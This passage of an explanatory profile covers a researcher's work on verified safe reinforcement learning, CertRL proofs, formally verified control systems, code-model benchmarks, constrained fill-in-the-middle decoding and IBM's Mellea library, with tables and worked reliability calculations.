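Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep-learning algorithm, which they also used as the learner inside VSRL. They built four simulated environments. In XO, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. In cruise control, a car follows another at a set distance. In goal finding, a robot crosses a field of obstacles. The fourth, called pointmesses, contains a trap: the agent earns rewards for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle creates more messes to clean. The figures are medians over at least four runs:

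| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

Enforcing safety reduced reward only slightly, and in cruise control VSRL earned much more reward than PPO. The preprint gives different figures for XO, with a reward of 10.5 for both agents and 7,500 unsafe actions for PPO. The published version does not explain the change.

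The zeros are good evidence that the detector worked well enough in these environments. But the images were simple drawings, and separate sensors supplied the agent's speed and heading in every environment except XO. Both agents struggled with goal finding and pointmesses. Because PPO ended with a negative reward in pointmesses, the experiment provides little evidence about an agent skilled enough to gain from the trap. Hunt and colleagues did not compare VSRL with any other safe-learning method.

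They expect the monitor to scale well, since checking an action only means putting numbers into a formula. Building and proving a model for each new environment is much harder. Choosing a random safe action may also be difficult when the set of safe actions has a complicated shape.

### What remained unproved

In their 2020 paper, Fulton and colleagues say that they could not show the vision system to be robust, and that it is hard to define what a correct vision system is. Most earlier proofs about image-recognition networks addressed whether a small change to a picture could change the network's answer. A car's vision system must also be consistent over time. It should not lose track of an object that passes behind another, and the object's position should change in a physically plausible way.

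No tool could prove such properties. Provers such as KeYmaera X handle time well but typically work on models with 10 to 15 differential equations, while verifiers for image networks handle many thousands of inputs but ignore time. Researchers have since verified closed loops that contain neural networks, but they are still selective about what they verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends proving properties of components that have explicit specifications instead of trying to verify an entire large model.

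IBM released the code as open source under the name *vsrl-framework*. The documentation lists Fulton and Hunt as contacts and describes three environments: cruise control, goal finding and a robot vacuum cleaner that must not break vases. Users can train a detector, train an agent and call KeYmaera X from Python, but they often have to translate the proved constraints into Python by hand, as Fulton and Platzer did in 2019.

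IBM appears to have created the *vsrl-framework* repository around the middle of 2020 and last changed the code about a year later, based on the dates in its Ecosyste.ms record. Fulton's GitHub profile now labels the repository a public archive, which means it is read-only.

### CertRL

A shield can keep an agent safe even if the learning algorithm has a bug, but the bug may still prevent the agent from learning anything useful. To address this risk, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that two classic algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the policy with the highest long-term reward. They knew of no earlier computer-checked proof of this.

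Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s, and repeatedly updates all the estimates:

```
new V(s) = max over actions a of the average of (reward + γ · V(next state))
```

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update is a contraction: each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce that error to less than 1 percent of its original size. The estimates therefore approach the same set of values from any starting guess, and Vajjha and colleagues prove that these are the values of the best policy.

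Textbook proofs of such facts involve long manipulations of limits and matrices. Vajjha and colleagues avoid most of this with a rule called contraction coinduction. To prove that the final values are at least as high as some estimate, they only need to show that one round of updating does not lower that estimate. The rule is used to reason about limits in the way that an invariant is used to reason about loops in KeYmaera X. Some of the Coq proofs are about as short as the English ones.

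Convergence and safety are different guarantees. In CertRL's example, a turtle on a five-by-five grid gains 1 point for a star and 2 for reaching the green square, and loses 10 for entering a red one. Convergence means the turtle's policy eventually earns the most points on average. The turtle can still enter red squares while it learns, and if the designer had set the penalty too low, the best policy might be to cross them.

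The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions whose probabilities are known in advance. They don't cover PPO or other deep-learning methods, so they don't apply to the learner inside VSRL. Vajjha and colleagues planned to combine CertRL with Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method and Bohrer's verified compilation to prove that a constrained learner is safe and converges. Fulton was the last of the five authors, and the paper doesn't specify what each contributed. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) presents the results again as joint work with Fulton and the other co-authors.

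### Divers, plasma and sensor attacks

Smaller projects from these years applied hybrid programs to other machines. *Verifiably Safe SCUBA Diving Using Commodity Sensors* (2019), a work-in-progress paper by Viren Bajaj, Karim Elmaaroufi, Fulton and Platzer, concerns divers who rely on ordinary, inexpensive sensors. *A Formally Verified Plasma Vertical Position Control Algorithm* (2020), by May Wu, Jessie Rosenberg and Fulton, concerns tokamaks, reactors that hold hot plasma in place with magnets. A faulty controller can damage a large reactor. The paper combines proof with numerical simulation to analyse the safety of an algorithm that controls the plasma's height.

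In *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Jian Xiang, Fulton and Stephen Chong study systems whose sensors an attacker has compromised. They compare a hybrid program with a copy in which the attacker controls some of the sensor readings. Their methods can prove that the attack does not affect the system's safety, or that it does not affect the parts of the system's state that designers most need to trust. One method expresses the comparison as a property of a single, larger program, so that existing provers for hybrid programs can check it.

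## What did Fulton do with language models at Amazon and IBM?

At Amazon Web Services, Fulton worked on CodeWhisperer, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and that later became part of Amazon Q Developer. The suggestions come from a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a short run of characters, such as a word or a bracket) at a time. At each step the model estimates how likely every possible token is to come next, and the software picks one. The resulting code may give wrong answers, or it may break the rules of the programming language and not run at all. Fulton wrote a paper with Amazon colleagues on each problem.

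### Testing code in many languages

The surest way to judge generated code is to run it on test cases, but in 2022 many test collections covered only Python. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) converted three Python collections into up to twelve other languages. Fulton was one of the paper's 25 authors.

Each problem consists of a few tests and a prompt, which gives the first line of a function and describes what the function should do. In one problem, the model must write a function `binomial_coeff(n, k)`, and a test checks whether `binomial_coeff(5, 2)` equals 10. Translating whole programs reliably is hard, but a program with fixed rules could translate the prompts and tests. The functions themselves didn't need translating because the model under test writes them.

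Java, unlike Python, requires programmers to declare the type of each value. The converter inferred types from the tests. If an argument was an integer in one test and a decimal in another, it chose the more general type. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which describes a rival benchmark, reports that this method produced catch-all types that are unusual in Java and Scala, and that the converter could not translate problems that needed these types into C++.

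Athiwaratkun and colleagues then trained their own models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Their main finding was that, at the larger sizes, a model trained on Python, Java and JavaScript together outperformed models trained on just one of them. The combined model was trained on as much of each language as each single-language model was, so it had three times as much training in total.

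Their proposed explanation is that files in one language often contain pieces of another. For example, a Python program for a website may contain JavaScript in a string. Models trained only on Python could write some JavaScript, while those trained only on Java or JavaScript scored close to zero on Python. The combined model had almost no advantage over the Python-only model on Python, which also fits the explanation. Coding models have improved enormously since 2022, so the scores are now of historical interest.

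### Constrained decoding

Tests can reject bad code only after a model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from producing text that breaks a given grammar. Existing methods worked when the model was adding to the end of a file, but programmers often ask for help in the middle. *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models* (Melcer, Fulton and colleagues, 2024) extended the technique to those insertions. The paper lists Fulton at the MIT-IBM lab and two of the other three authors at Amazon, which suggests that the work began before Fulton returned to IBM.

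Suppose the model has to fill this gap:

```
total = add(a, ____)
print(total)
```

If the model proposes `]`, the parser rejects it immediately, because no later text could make `add(a, ]` valid. If the model writes `b)`, the text fits what comes before the gap but not what comes after, since the line would end in two closing parentheses. The model can't stop there, but it can continue to `b) + (c`, which makes the line valid again. If it writes only `b`, it can stop.

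The parser therefore answers two questions. Let L be the set of valid programs and β the text after the gap. The texts that β would complete form a set called the right quotient:

```
L/β = { α : α followed by β is in L }
```

The model may stop when the text before the cursor belongs to this set. It may add a token if some further text would then bring the whole text into the set.

To answer quickly, Melcer and colleagues adapted Earley's algorithm, a parsing method from 1970 that keeps track of unfinished grammar rules. In simplified form, the rules for a function call are:

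```
Call    -> Expr ( Args )
Args    -> nothing | Expr ArgCont
ArgCont -> nothing | , Expr ArgCont
```

After `add(a,` all three rules are unfinished. Together they require another expression, then perhaps more commas and expressions, then a closing parenthesis. The method turns these remaining requirements into a new grammar. It accounts for the text after the gap by running the same procedure in reverse from the end of the file. The parser does this work once per gap, so checking each new token takes little computation.

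Python's indentation makes the job harder because it determines which block a line belongs to, so the meaning of the lines after the gap may depend on text the model has yet to write. Melcer and colleagues chose to accept every valid arrangement, even though this lets through a few invalid ones. Fulton's 2014 string types instead rejected some harmless programs so that they would never accept a dangerous one. The looser rule makes sense here because a missed syntax error in a code suggestion does little harm.

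For the experiments, they cut ten gaps in each of 9,539 Python files and had SantaCoder, an open code model, fill them. In one set the gaps imitated a programmer typing, and in the other they began at random points. The table gives the share of completed files that Python could parse:

| Method | Typing gaps | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| No constraint, but Python's parser looks for a valid stopping point | 94.6% | 96.1% |
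| Constrained decoding | 95.0% | 96.5% |

Constrained decoding removed most of the syntax errors, but so did the much simpler method of using an ordinary parser to find where to cut off the model's output. The simpler method worked because the unconstrained model often wrote a usable completion and then failed to stop. Constrained decoding improved on it by less than half a percentage point. It can be faster, because the ordinary parser must reread the entire file after every token, but the prototype was faster only with long files and long completions.

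With constrained decoding, 4,725 attempts to fill typing gaps failed. The parser wrongly accepted 29 of them. In the others, the model never produced output that connected with the text after the gap, sometimes because it kept writing import statements until it ran out of tokens.

Checking grammar doesn't show whether `add` was the right function to call. Melcer and colleagues suggest that later versions could check other properties of unfinished programs, including types, memory safety and whether the code cleans text typed by users (the subject of the 2014 paper).

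### Mellea

At IBM, Fulton started Mellea, an open-source Python library for writing programs that call language models, with Hendrik Strobelt, whose background is in searching and visualising large document collections. An undated IBM Research interview with the two seems to be from late 2025, based on its mentions of ChatGPT's debut three years earlier and of a recent Stanford paper, *Intelligence per Watt*, which appeared on 11 November 2025. Fulton and Strobelt had begun "nearly a year" before the interview, so around the start of 2025.

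Mellea belongs to a research programme that IBM calls generative computing, which treats a call to a language model as one operation in an ordinary program. Generative Computing's *Back to Basics*, a blog post from September 2025, explains that language models can follow instructions, but that models at the time often made mistakes with loops and branches, which conventional code handles easily. So a programmer using Mellea breaks a long prompt into small tasks, writes the loops and branches in Python, and calls the model only where a task needs it.

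The central pattern is instruct-validate-repair:

1. Send the model a task and a list of requirements.
2. Test the reply against each requirement.
3. If one fails, tell the model why and ask again, up to a set number of times.

A call may look like this:

```
m.instruct("Draft an email asking a supplier for a refund.",
           requirements=["Stay polite.", max_length])
```

Here Mellea checks the `max_length` requirement with an attached line of Python that counts the words. "Stay polite" has no code attached, so Mellea uses a language model to check whether the email complies. According to Mellea's *The Instruction Model*, the library by default makes one attempt, and up to two more if a requirement fails.

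If every attempt fails, Mellea sets a success flag to false and lets the program continue, leaving the programmer to decide what to do next. The example in the documentation uses the first attempt anyway. But an ordinary call returns only the text, so a programmer who forgets to request the flag may unknowingly pass on an email that failed its checks.

### How much retrying helps

Suppose a program makes ten calls in a row, each with a 90 percent chance of a correct result. All ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the program has a perfect checker and allows three independent tries per call, a call fails only if all three tries do, with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. All ten calls then succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 percent.

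That calculation needs a checker that never errs and failures that are independent. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a fifth of the wrong answers. Each try is then correct with probability 0.9, wrong but accepted with probability 0.02, and wrong and rejected with probability 0.08. Over three tries, a step ends in a correct answer with probability

```
0.9 × (1 + 0.08 + 0.08²) ≈ 0.978
```

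and ten steps in a row do so about 80 percent of the time. Alternatively, keep the perfect checker but suppose that half of the failures come from tasks the model cannot do, however often it tries. One step in twenty is then hopeless, and the whole program succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

| Ten steps, 90% reliable per try | All correct | Known failure | Undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
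| No checker, one try | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Perfect checker, three independent tries | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers | 80% | under 1% | 20% |
| Perfect checker, half of failures always repeat | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Mellea's *Generative Programming* states that the chance of meeting the requirements approaches 1 as the number of retries grows, but in the last two cases even unlimited retries would leave the figures at about 80 and 60 percent. Mellea does send the model the reason for each failure, which may keep it from repeating some of them, but this feedback cannot help with an error that the checker misses.

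Fulton places great importance on whether anyone notices a failure. In the interview, Fulton calls a 10 percent failure rate "unacceptable" when nobody knows where the failures will occur, and compares it to an email program that fails to send every tenth message or sends it to everyone. By that standard, the program that succeeds 60 percent of the time and reports the rest may be more useful than the one that succeeds 80 percent of the time but leaves nearly all its errors unreported.

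### Checks by code and checks by a model

Fulton's example of a good check is looking up the citations in a legal brief. Software can search for each one in a database of case law and reject it if the case isn't there. The lookup gives the same answer every time and doesn't depend on how convincing the citation looks. It shows only that the case exists, though, and a real case may have nothing to do with the argument.

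Ordinary code can't determine whether a case supports an argument, so a programmer might ask a language model to judge. The judge may misread the case too, and if the same model wrote the brief, it may well repeat the mistake. In Mellea's *Principles of Generative Programming*, the developers warn that such judges are "not presumptively robust" and advise using plain Python wherever possible. Yet Mellea uses a model judge by default for any requirement without code attached. According to Mellea's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, the library checks only whether the word "yes" appears anywhere in the judge's reply, so "I cannot say yes" would count as a pass.

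The tutorial also borrows terms from program verification, such as preconditions, postconditions and invariants, but uses them in a weaker sense. A dL proof covers every run of a machine's model before the machine moves, whereas a Mellea check covers one output after the language model has produced it and gives no assurance about the next. Mellea's checks are closer to the runtime monitors in Fulton's doctoral work, but those monitors were backed by a safety proof, which Mellea lacks. Its checks are only as reliable as the code or judge that performs them.

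### Current state and evidence

Mellea is still in active development. Version 0.9.0 came out on 12 November 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and its package page lists support for models from several suppliers besides IBM. The library now also uses constrained decoding. A programmer can declare that a function returns a user's name as text and age as an integer, and Mellea enforces that format as the model generates text, which guarantees that the age is an integer but not that it is correct.

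There is no known evaluation of Mellea from outside IBM. IBM's researchers make claims for the approach in the abstract of *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, a 2026 talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They say that small trained add-ons to a model can match or beat prompting at checking constraints and detecting invented facts, at lower cost, but the abstract contains no figures. It is therefore unclear whether programs built with Mellea fail less often than those built with other tools.

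### Fulton's public views

In the interview, Fulton describes the aim as doing "big model things with small models". Fulton argues that small models use less energy because they work with shorter prompts and don't need the most powerful chips or the cooling for them. The extra calls for checking reduce the savings, but Strobelt expects users will still be better off because tokens are cheap.

Fulton defines long-term success as an open model and open software that developers design together, as closed AI companies already do with their own products. Fulton openly says that IBM benefits if models and the software around them become commodities.

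Fulton also expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" within a few years, and thinks a new PhD student might do well to study general-purpose robots in China, which has an ecosystem for them that the United States lacks. More broadly, Fulton is excited that AI now lets people build powerful software without first learning a lot of mathematics and engineering.

The interview does not touch on AI risk, alignment or regulation, and no public statement by Fulton on these subjects has come to light.
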